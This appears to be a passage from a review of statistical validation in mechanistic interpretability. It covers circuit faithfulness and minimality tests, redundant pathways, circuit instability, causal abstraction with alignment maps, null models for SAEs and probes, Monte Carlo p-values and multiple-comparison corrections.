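- **Induction** continues a repeated sequence, such as "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley".
- **Docstring** predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
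- **Indirect object identification (IOI)** completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- **Greater-Than** completes the sentence about the war.

The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are in GPT-2 small, and the other two are in toy transformers.

An ideal circuit should pass three strict tests. The equivalence test requires the circuit to outscore the full model between 40% and 60% of the time. The independence test requires that the score of what remains after removing the circuit be unrelated to the full model's score. The minimality test requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than an irrelevant edge. Shi and colleagues measured how much irrelevant edges matter by adding random paths to the circuit and removing one of the new edges each time.

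| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test ignores the size of a circuit's errors, so a circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails, while one with large errors passes if it scores above the model as often as below it. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one. The minimality failures are easier to interpret, because removing about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit, or a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, hardly changed faithfulness.

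A more flexible test compares the circuit with random ones. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random walks from the model's input to its output until the circuit had a chosen number of edges. They drew 100 such circuits and tested whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of all random circuits of that size. To show this at the 5% significance level, the published circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

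The induction and docstring circuits passed when compared with random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed when compared with random circuits containing 90%. Beating circuits of the same size would be weak evidence, because researchers had searched for the published circuits but not the random ones. Beating much larger circuits is more convincing. If a task needs 20 particular edges and a random circuit includes each edge with probability 0.9, it contains all 20 only about 12% of the time. So these results suggest that the published circuits contain edges that the task needs.

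Removing a circuit gave less clear results. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But with patching, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model. This strange result disappeared with zero ablation, so the measured damage depends partly on the replacement values.

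All these random circuits come from the trained network, so comparing against them tests whether the chosen edges are special within that network, but not whether the same search would find an equally faithful circuit in a random one. A random network's outputs are arbitrary, but one could still search for a small circuit that reproduces them.

### Two sufficient pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of how several circuits can be equally faithful. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

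$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

The output always equals $X$, and either node would be enough to produce it. There are four possible circuits, depending on which nodes we keep. Setting the other nodes to 0 gives:

| Nodes kept | Output | Error if $X = 1$ with probability $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $p$ |
| A | $X$ | 0 |
| B | $X$ | 0 |
| A and B | $X$ | 0 |

Three circuits are perfectly faithful: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest rules out the circuit with both nodes, the only one that describes the whole mechanism, and leaves a tie between A and B. Swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged, so no other preference for simplicity can break the tie unless it treats them differently. With ten copies of the input instead of two, there would be 1,023 faithful circuits, and ten of them would tie for smallest.

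In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if ideal data would determine it uniquely. The circuit here is not identifiable from faithfulness, even with more examples of $X$ and $Y$.

Interventions on single nodes do help distinguish the circuits. If $X = 0$ and we force A to be 1, the real model outputs 1. The circuit that keeps only B leaves out A, so it wrongly predicts 0. Similarly, forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit that keeps only A. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result correctly.

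However, the wrong intervention can be misleading. Setting A to 0 in the full model changes nothing, because B still carries the input, and setting B to 0 changes nothing either. A researcher who removed one node at a time would conclude that neither matters. Real networks can compensate for damage in a similar way, which researchers call the hydra effect.

The replacement value also affects which circuits are faithful. If we set the missing nodes to 1 instead of 0, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B both always output 1, so only the circuit with both nodes is faithful. We can see this because the example has two nodes and a known rule. In a large network, the redundant pathways may differ from one input to the next, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate them.

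### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched in two ways.

They first looked for circuits by testing every subnetwork, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. For example, a neuron whose activation is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on can be read as OR or as AND, depending on where the boundary between the ranges is. An interpretation counted as valid if each gate's value followed from the gates before it. The circuits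 had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could act as each gate. They tested each candidate with interchange interventions, which replace a part's value with the value it has on another input. They found 159 perfect placements that could not be extended, including some for each algorithm.

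The first total overstates how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. These come from only six ways of dividing the neurons' activations into 0 and 1, each listed four times with different gates. The four versions differ only in what a gate would output for combinations of values that never occur on normal inputs. But even six interpretations of one small circuit are too many if the aim is to find the algorithm the network uses. The search also left out some explanations, such as those in which several neurons together represent one gate.

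As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when it started from algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because it left less of the network for redundant pathways. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, such exhaustive searches find many incompatible explanations for random networks too.

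Nobody can search a language model in this way. The largest network in the study distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in large models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

Even if an explanation only has to be useful for prediction or control, it can still need evidence that rules out others that fit equally well. In the two-pathway example, someone who accepts the circuit with only A and disables A to stop the behaviour will fail, because B still produces it. For some purposes, though, it is reasonable to accept a useful explanation without ruling out the alternatives.

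### Circuits that change with the data and settings

For large models, researchers usually search for circuits by scoring every edge. The score of edge $e$ on input $x$ is the change in the output measure $Y$ when the edge carries its value from an altered input $x'$:

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

where $M_e(x)$ is the edge's value on input $x$. They average the scores over a dataset and keep the important edges. Exact scores are expensive, so a common shortcut, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates them from gradients.

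Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable the resulting circuits are. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across inputs was often about half the mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples of the data and compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in either.

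The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their edges. The index averaged about 0.80 when the researchers reworded the prompts, but they did this for only two of the three tasks, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of the method gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. The two were about equally good, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, but they shared only three edges (an overlap index of 0.086). Overlaps on the IOI task were as low as 0.07, but those circuits disagreed with the model on about 70% of inputs or more, so their low overlap doesn't show that several good circuits exist.

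Méloux and colleagues also point out that instability does not prove that a circuit is unidentifiable, since some of it may come from small samples or crude approximations. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) supports this. Its method, CEAP, found circuits that were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG, an improved version of EAP, and at least as stable under resampling. It also reports that different prompt templates activate different circuits, so researchers who mix templates may be looking for one circuit where there are several.

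Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under bootstrap resampling is above 0.8. But if a network has two pathways, A and B, a method biased toward A could meet this standard by returning A every time. Stability therefore doesn't show that A is the only pathway.

### Matching a random network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stronger claim than a circuit, namely that a network implements a particular algorithm and stores each of the algorithm's variables somewhere in its activations. For the IOI task, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order of the names. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the second name is repeated, so the answer is the first, Juana. If the first name is repeated,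 the answer is the second.

An interchange intervention tests where the network stores this variable. One runs the network on a sentence with the other order, copies the supposed variable into the run on the original sentence, and checks whether the answer changes to Kristi. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's. (The causal editing test for SAEs makes a similar swap with latents.)

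Few researchers expect a variable to occupy a fixed set of neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that converts the activations $\mathbf{h}$ into new coordinates. It swaps some of the coordinates and converts the result back:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}\left[\phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}})\right]\big)$$

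Training adjusts the map $\phi$ until the network's outputs after the swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The method is therefore adaptive, and a high IIA may result more from the map than from the network. The original version limits this risk by allowing only linear maps that preserve distances, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

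Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must give different activations at every layer, and every answer must be reachable from some activation vector at every layer. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's variables. The proof constructs a suitable map:

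1. Only countably many activation vectors arise from real inputs, but each coordinate can take uncountably many values. So $\phi$ can give every such vector a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the vector, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm.
2. Swapping coordinates between two codes usually gives a combination that no real input produces. This combination still contains enough information to work out the answer that the algorithm requires.
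3. Since no real input uses these combinations, $\phi^{-1}$ can send each one to any unused activation vector from which the later layers give the required answer. There are uncountably many to choose from, so no two combinations have to share one.

The map is in effect a lookup table that contains the algorithm, so the network only has to give different inputs different activations and turn suitable activations into answers.

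The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover random networks, and the evidence for those comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible nonlinear maps on the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With random weights, IIA on the IOI task was close to perfect at every model size. The two smallest models never learned the task even when fully trained, but the maps could still match the algorithm to them, though less accurately. In a much smaller network that compares pairs of inputs, IIA with random weights exceeded 80%.

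The activations of the random Pythia models still contain the names and their order, so a flexible map can compute the answer from them, as probes can on random networks. The map can then learn which activations make the random upper layers output the right name.

The usual reply is that the maps must be restricted, most simply to linear ones. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. The most flexible nonlinear map, which had eight layers, had nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training, so its IIA gave no information about what the model had learned.

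Sutter and colleagues lean towards this reply for their own experiment but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so linear maps, too, may have learned part of the task. Earlier studies had also found above-chance results on random models. If a network stores a variable in a nonlinear form, a linear map may miss it. In the small comparison network, the variables seemed to become hard to find in the third layer with linear maps, but nonlinear maps found them equally well in every layer. The conclusion about where the network stores a variable depended on the type of map.

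Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs is another way to detect whether it is a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues trained a map with one set of names and tested it with another. IIA was low, although the same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names. A map that captured a general variable for the order of the names should have worked with any names.

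## Which null model should be used, and how is the test run?

A good null model removes the property the claim is about and keeps as much of the rest as possible. The researcher runs the same analysis on many null models and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network. This gives a p-value, but the size of the difference in scores usually matters more.

### Matching the null model to the claim

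| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-initialisation | Architecture and input text | Everything learned, including embeddings and the scale of the weights | Training produced the result |
| Norm-matched random weights | Also the mean and variance of each weight matrix | The arrangement of the weights | The result depends on more than the scale of the weights |
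| Random blocks with trained embeddings | The learned token vectors | Everything learned in the layers above them | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| Early checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Later learning | The result arose later in training |
| Rotated activations | All distances and angles between activation vectors | The neurons' axes | Single neurons are natural units |
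| Shuffled labels | The network, its activations and how common each label is | The link between activations and labels | The activity is related to the property |
| Frozen dictionary | The network and the rest of the SAE's training | Learning of the latents' directions | The SAE needs learned directions for its score |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends most of these, but not the frozen dictionary, which randomises the tool instead of the network.

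Suppose someone reports a latent for sarcasm in layer 10 of a language model. If the claim is only that the latent is more active on sarcastic sentences, shuffling the labels is a sufficient test. If the claim is that the model learned to detect sarcasm, the comparison should be with a network that has norm-matched random weights, because sarcastic sentences may share words such as "brilliant" and a random network also responds to words. If the claim is that the layers work out sarcasm from context, the random network should also keep the trained embeddings. The same latent could pass the first test and fail the other two.

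*ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for finding neurons that respond to particular concepts, keeps each example's labels together when it shuffles them. A sentence that receives the label "cat" therefore also receives "animal", so the null model preserves the relations between concepts.

### Weak, strong and badly matched null models

A null model is too weak if it also destroys another property that would produce the result by itself. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) trained SAEs on networks that solve differential equations, and looked for latents that follow physical quantities such as the steepness of a shock wave. These quantities vary smoothly over space and time, and so does nearly everything such a network computes. Shuffling a quantity's values across the grid destroys the smoothness, so every quantity passed that test easily.

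Patil and colleagues instead compared each network with five untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations. This is a much harder test, because the null networks are smooth too and most of them have learned some physics. For Burgers' equation, which describes how shocks form, a linear probe recovered the diffusion term with an $R^2$ of 0.66, compared with less than 0.08 for 95% of the null networks.

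A null is also too weak if it leaves out the search. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) fits a direction to a model's activations and tests whether moving the activations along it changes the output. One of its nulls is a random direction drawn with the same covariance as the activations, which tests only whether a typical direction would have the same effect. The other is a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels, which also accounts for effects the fitting procedure can produce by itself. The shuffled-label null was the stricter test.

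Some scores cannot change under the null. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) evaluates proposed mappings from one language model's activations to another's. Linear CKA, a popular measure of similarity, compares the two sets of activations without using the mapping. Randomly rotating the mapping lowered its $R^2$ on new data to about −0.96 but left the CKA unchanged. A rule that accepted a mapping when either score exceeded 0.5 therefore accepted 12 of 20 null mappings.

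A null model is too strong if it keeps the property being tested. Ecologists know this problem from food webs and similar networks. *The structure of tropical bat–plant interaction networks* uses random networks that roughly preserve each species' number of interactions, although uneven totals are a known cause of the nested pattern under study. According to the study, a real network that looks like its null may still have structure, because these totals alone may produce it. An early checkpoint used as a null can mislead in the same way, because it keeps whatever the network had already learned.

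A badly matched null can reverse a result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often two defensible analyses of the same behaviour disagree about which parts of a model are responsible. Pooled over circuits of all sizes, the analyses disagreed in 73% of pairs for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones, so the discovered circuits looked less stable. But a random circuit with more than 1,000 edges touches every component of the model, so all such circuits lead to the same claim. When the comparison held circuit size fixed, the rates were 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones.

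When a quantity such as size affects the score, the null should match the real system on that quantity. Liardi and colleagues, for example, use random systems with the same total information as the real one. No null will match on everything. *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters* compared several nulls for networks of brain regions and found that none could serve as a gold standard. In its denser networks, the choice of null affected which of two groups of people scored higher. It is therefore safer to report results for two or three nulls than for only one.

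### The Monte Carlo test

The test has four steps:

1. Choose the claim, the null model and the test statistic before looking at the results.
2. Run the full analysis on the trained network and record its score.
3. Draw $B$ null models independently and run the same analysis on each. This includes training a new SAE or probe and repeating every choice, such as picking the best layer.
4. Count the null scores that are at least as high as the trained network's score, and compute

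$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

The formula follows from ranking the scores. If the trained network's score came from the same distribution as the null scores, it would be equally likely to have any of the $B+1$ ranks. If $b$ null scores are at least as high as the trained network's score, the trained network has rank $b+1$, and the chance of ranking that high or higher is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

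Dividing $b$ by $B$ gives too many false positives, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*. With 20 null models, a network that ranks second among the 21 scores would get a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, and pass at the 5% level. A network with nothing to find ranks first or second 2/21 of the time, so the real false-positive rate is 9.5%. The threshold in *PhysSAE* has a similar weakness, because a score can exceed the 95th percentile of 20 null scores and still be lower than the highest null score.

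The error gets worse with many tests. If a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and no gene has any effect, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for multiple comparisons can remove these zeros, because multiplying zero by 30,000 still gives zero.

With the correct formula, the test is valid for any $B$. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* notes that 19, 99 or 999 draws give a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. For shuffled labels, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if no shuffle is effectively the same as another or as the actual labels. Most software allows repeats, which makes the p-values slightly too large.

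A small $B$ has two costs, even though the test is valid. It can miss real differences: with 20 draws, the trained network passes only by beating all 20. If 1% of random networks would score as high as it does, that happens 82% of the time, and if 5% would, it happens 36% of the time. The p-value also varies between repetitions, with a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B+1}}$$

At $p = 0.05$, the standard error of the estimated p-value is 0.022 with 99 draws. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* calculates that about 1,900 draws would reduce it to 0.005.

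The ranking argument has a firmer basis for shuffled labels than for random networks. If the labels have nothing to do with the activity, the actual labels are one of many equally likely arrangements. But a trained network's weights are not a random draw from a Gaussian distribution, and we know before the test that they differ from random weights. With random networks, a low p-value therefore shows only that the score is higher than random weights usually give, and any difference between the two kinds of weights could be the cause. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of brain activity, accordingly calls its random networks "a matched reference, not a permutation null".

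The test also applies to only one trained network, so claiming that training generally produces a result requires several training runs. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends comparing a trained model with its own random initialisation. If training made no difference, the trained model would score higher half the time, so one pair can't give a p-value below 0.5. With five independently trained models, all five would score higher than their own initialisations only 1/32 of the time, or about 3%.

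### An invented example

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a language model and its latents have an average auto-interpretability score of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.50. The researcher then makes 20 networks with norm-matched random weights and trains a new SAE on each. Their scores average 0.78, and all are below 0.82. (These numbers are made up.) The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + 0}{20 + 1} = \frac{1}{21} \approx 0.048$$

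so the result is significant at the 5% level. The share of the above-chance score that exceeds the null is

$$\frac{0.82 - 0.78}{0.82 - 0.50} = \frac{0.04}{0.32} = \frac{1}{8}$$

Random networks, which have learned nothing, also show seven eighths of the model's lead over guessing. The model is significantly better than random networks, but a paper that reports only the p-value leaves out the more important fact that the results are mostly the same.

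The p-value depends heavily on how many random networks are tested. If 999 random networks had all scored below 0.82, with the same average, the p-value would be 0.001, but the difference would still be 0.04. Neither the p-value nor the difference divided by the standard deviation of the random networks' scores measures how important the difference is, as the probes for latitude and longitude showed for the latter.

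A sample of 20 random networks also leaves some uncertainty in the result. Even if 14% of all random networks scored 0.82 or more, a sample of that size would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

An average difference of 0.04 could come from every latent scoring slightly higher, or from a fifth of them scoring 0.20 higher and the rest no higher, which is why the fraction 1/8 does not mean that an eighth of the latents are real. The second case would be far more interesting, so the distribution of scores is worth publishing along with the average.

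### Testing 500 latents

Researchers often want to know which latents pass, not just whether the average does. If someone tests 500 latents separately at the 5% level and none has any real effect, about 25 will pass. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/500, or 0.0001. Since the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, each latent needs at least 9,999 null draws:

$$\frac{1}{B+1} \le \frac{0.05}{500} \quad\Rightarrow\quad B \ge 9{,}999$$

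Generating 9,999 null results by shuffling labels takes little compute, because the activations stay the same and only a simple calculation is repeated. Using random networks is impractical, because training 9,999 SAEs at the 12 hours each that Korznikov and colleagues needed would take one GPU almost 14 years. It is also unclear what the null for a particular latent would be, since a latent in the trained network's SAE has no counterpart in an SAE trained on a random network.

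Latents from one random network are not independent repetitions, because they share its weights, its text and one SAE training run. Pooling 500 latents from each of twenty random networks gives 10,000 null scores, but not 10,000 independent ones. Treating them as independent is a mistake biologists call pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

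Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) examined a close parallel in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*: experiments that treat the parents and measure the offspring. Ten pups from one treated mother are not ten tests of the treatment, yet only 22% of the studies had clearly replicated the right unit. Training is likewise something that happens to a whole network. If the scores of two latents from the same network had a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 null latents would tell us as much about the average score as

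$$\frac{10{,}000}{1 + 499 \times 0.1} \approx 196$$

independent ones.

It is better to compare each latent's score with the highest score in each null draw. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, for brain imaging, that at least one false positive occurs exactly when the highest null score exceeds the threshold. Limiting how often that happens therefore limits the chance of any false positive. Nineteen draws are enough for a 5% test, however many latents there are. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* points out that this method requires no extra assumptions.

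*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies this method to SAE latents. The largest difference in average activity between two conditions was 31.55. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference in the whole dictionary averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so $p = 1/201$. Latents with large activations dominate a maximum of raw differences, so a weakly active latent might respond just as selectively and never reach the threshold. Dividing each difference by its standard error would make the test fairer.

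This method would fail for auto-interpretability scores on random networks. Almost any random network has some latent that is active on a single word and scores close to 1, so hardly any latent in a trained network could exceed the maximum score from the random networks. More null draws would not fix this, because the problem is with the score.

Anyone willing to accept a few false positives can control the false discovery rate instead. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for sentiment in film reviews, using the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M. The method gives each latent a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same correlations to the other latents but no further connection to the labels. A regression then uses both, and latent $j$ gets the score

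$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is its own coefficient and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is its knockoff's. A latent with no effect is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The procedure selected 129 latents at a target rate of 10%, which means that about 13 false ones would be normal.

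The result doesn't justify Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of latents are noise or spurious correlations. A regression of this kind often drops a latent because another one carries the same information, and a latent unrelated to sentiment may still represent something else. The guarantee also holds only if the method models the latents' distribution correctly, and Enkhbayar used a Gaussian, which poorly describes latents that are mostly zero. Because the test uses labels, it also doesn't show whether training produced the 129 latents.

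### Does full re-initialisation remove every artefact?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines a dead salmon artefact as an explanation that a method returns for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It says that "no dead salmon artifacts can remain" if the null model re-initialises all the weights.

We can check the claim by treating a random network as if it were the trained one. We draw 20 random networks, take one more from the same distribution, and test it against the 20. The extra network has the highest score 1/21 of the time, so 4.8% of networks with nothing to find will pass. The paper guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most the chosen level. If someone tests each of BERT's 12 layers at the 5% level without a correction, the chance that at least one layer of a random network passes could be as high as 46% if the layers were independent. The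 layers are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but still well above 5%.

Re-initialised networks also don't represent networks that are trained but lack the mechanism in question. Suppose a probe for chess positions does better on a trained language model than on random ones, but only because training on any text makes individual tokens easier to read. The probe would pass the test even if the model had learned nothing about chess. The networks that Patil and colleagues trained on other equations are a better control for this kind of error.

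A weaker version of the claim is right. A result that a method regularly produces on random networks can't count as a finding, and the test limits how often chance results are accepted as findings.

Rejecting every null may not be enough to support an interpretation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* named each SAE latent after the next token most strongly associated with its activity. To qualify, the token had to come next at least four times as often as normal when the latent was active. This rule rejected all 16 null latents, such as random directions. The paper then removed each latent's contribution and checked whether the model's predictions of that token worsened more than its other predictions. They did for 45% of the named latents and 0.5% of similar latents with other names.

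So the names carry information, but more than half of them failed the causal test. Some of those failures may come from the test itself. In the two larger-model settings, the test often missed directions built to affect the token, so its results there are hard to interpret. On the smaller model, it detected 90% of such directions, and 40% of the named latents passed.

### What should a paper report?

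*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a simplified model that predicts the answers to questions about the network. A researcher chooses the questions $q$ and how often each is asked ($\mu$), the kinds of explanation allowed ($\mathcal{E}$), and a measure of error ($D$). The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest average error:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\right]$$

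For a probe, the question is which label goes with an activation vector, the allowed explanations are linear maps, and the error is the share of wrong labels. For a circuit, the questions are about the network's output after removing the parts outside the circuit.

The paper asks authors to report six things:

- the behaviour, inputs and kinds of explanation they considered
- the error that remains even for the best explanation
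- whether other explanations fit equally well, and if so, the whole set
- how much the result varies with seeds, data and settings
- comparisons with explicit null models
- whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic

Authors don't have to use the notation, but they should be able to state their choices. Someone can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, and the proposal only makes that choice visible.

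The paper argues that these tests take little compute. Rotations and shuffled labels need at most one pass through the network, resampling can reuse saved activations, and 20 null draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05. This is fair for probes but too optimistic for SAEs, because rotations don't test SAEs and every random network needs a new one. At 12 hours each, 20 draws would take ten days on one GPU. Someone with less compute could run three random networks and report the difference in scores without a p-value, which is still far better than reporting no comparison.

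The proposals exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. They also exempt studies of what people understand from an explanation, and systems with no fixed distribution of inputs. The exemption for exploration is sensible, since few people would look for surprising latents if each one required 20 random networks. But readers often treat exploratory results as established. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) had language models compare the claims in interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Each model rated between 34% and 51% of the claims as stronger than the method supports, though the models agreed with one another only moderately. The paper's checklist also allows exploratory work, as long as researchers state the limits of their evidence.

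### Objections to the proposals

Some researchers think the answer is better methods, not more statistics. When the first version of the work by Heap and colleagues appeared, commenters in the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* blamed the way researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. One said that an SAE on a random transformer would never contain a latent that tracks a token's position in the text. This may be true, but checking it requires running the null model. It isn't obviously true of transformers that add a separate vector for each position, because random vectors also differ from one position to the next.

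*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the better methods, such as limits on the size of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers invented one at a time. Null models and better methods are probably both necessary. A null model can show that a score is bad, but researchers still have to invent a better score, such as Bricken and colleagues' test of which tokens a latent promotes.

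Mechanistic realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, which research should aim to discover. On this view, a failed null test shows that the measurement was poor, and the algorithm is there regardless. The paper doesn't dispute this, but argues that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. This is a stricter demand than faithfulness, because in the network with two sufficient pathways, a perfectly faithful circuit could still be the wrong one.

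The most practical objection is that explanations should be judged by whether they help with real tasks. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that success stories are rapidly becoming more common. Success on a task is good evidence, but it also has to be compared with a baseline, such as the keyword searches and trained classifiers in the tests of neurons on harmful text. A comparison with random networks is relevant only if the developers also claim that their tool works because of something the model has learned.
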